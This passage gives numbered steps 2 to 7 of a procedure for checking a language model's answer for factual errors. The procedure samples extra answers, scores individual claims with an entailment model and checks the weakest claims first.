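2. Otherwise, draw five more answers to the same prompt and split only the audited answer into claims. Check that each claim makes sense alone, and separate dates from the events they belong to.
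3. Test each claim against every complete sample with a three-label entailment model. Use overlapping windows if a sample exceeds the model's input limit. Rank the claims by their average entailment probability, and record how many samples support, contradict or omit each one.
4. Check the lowest-ranked claims first, starting with any that a sample contradicts. If a doubtful claim has a single short answer, such as a year, ask about it separately. Doing this for five claims takes 35 calls instead of the 175 needed for all 25, though no experiment described here tested this combination.
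5. To rank whole answers, average the claim scores. Grade a small set of answers on the intended subject first, and use it to choose between entailment and non-contradiction, since the better choice differed between biographies and other subjects.
6. Rebuild the answer only if losing true details is acceptable. Choose the threshold on graded claims from the same subject, and keep the removed claims and their scores available to the reader.
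7. If an error would be costly, check the well-supported claims too, using an outside source or at least a different model.
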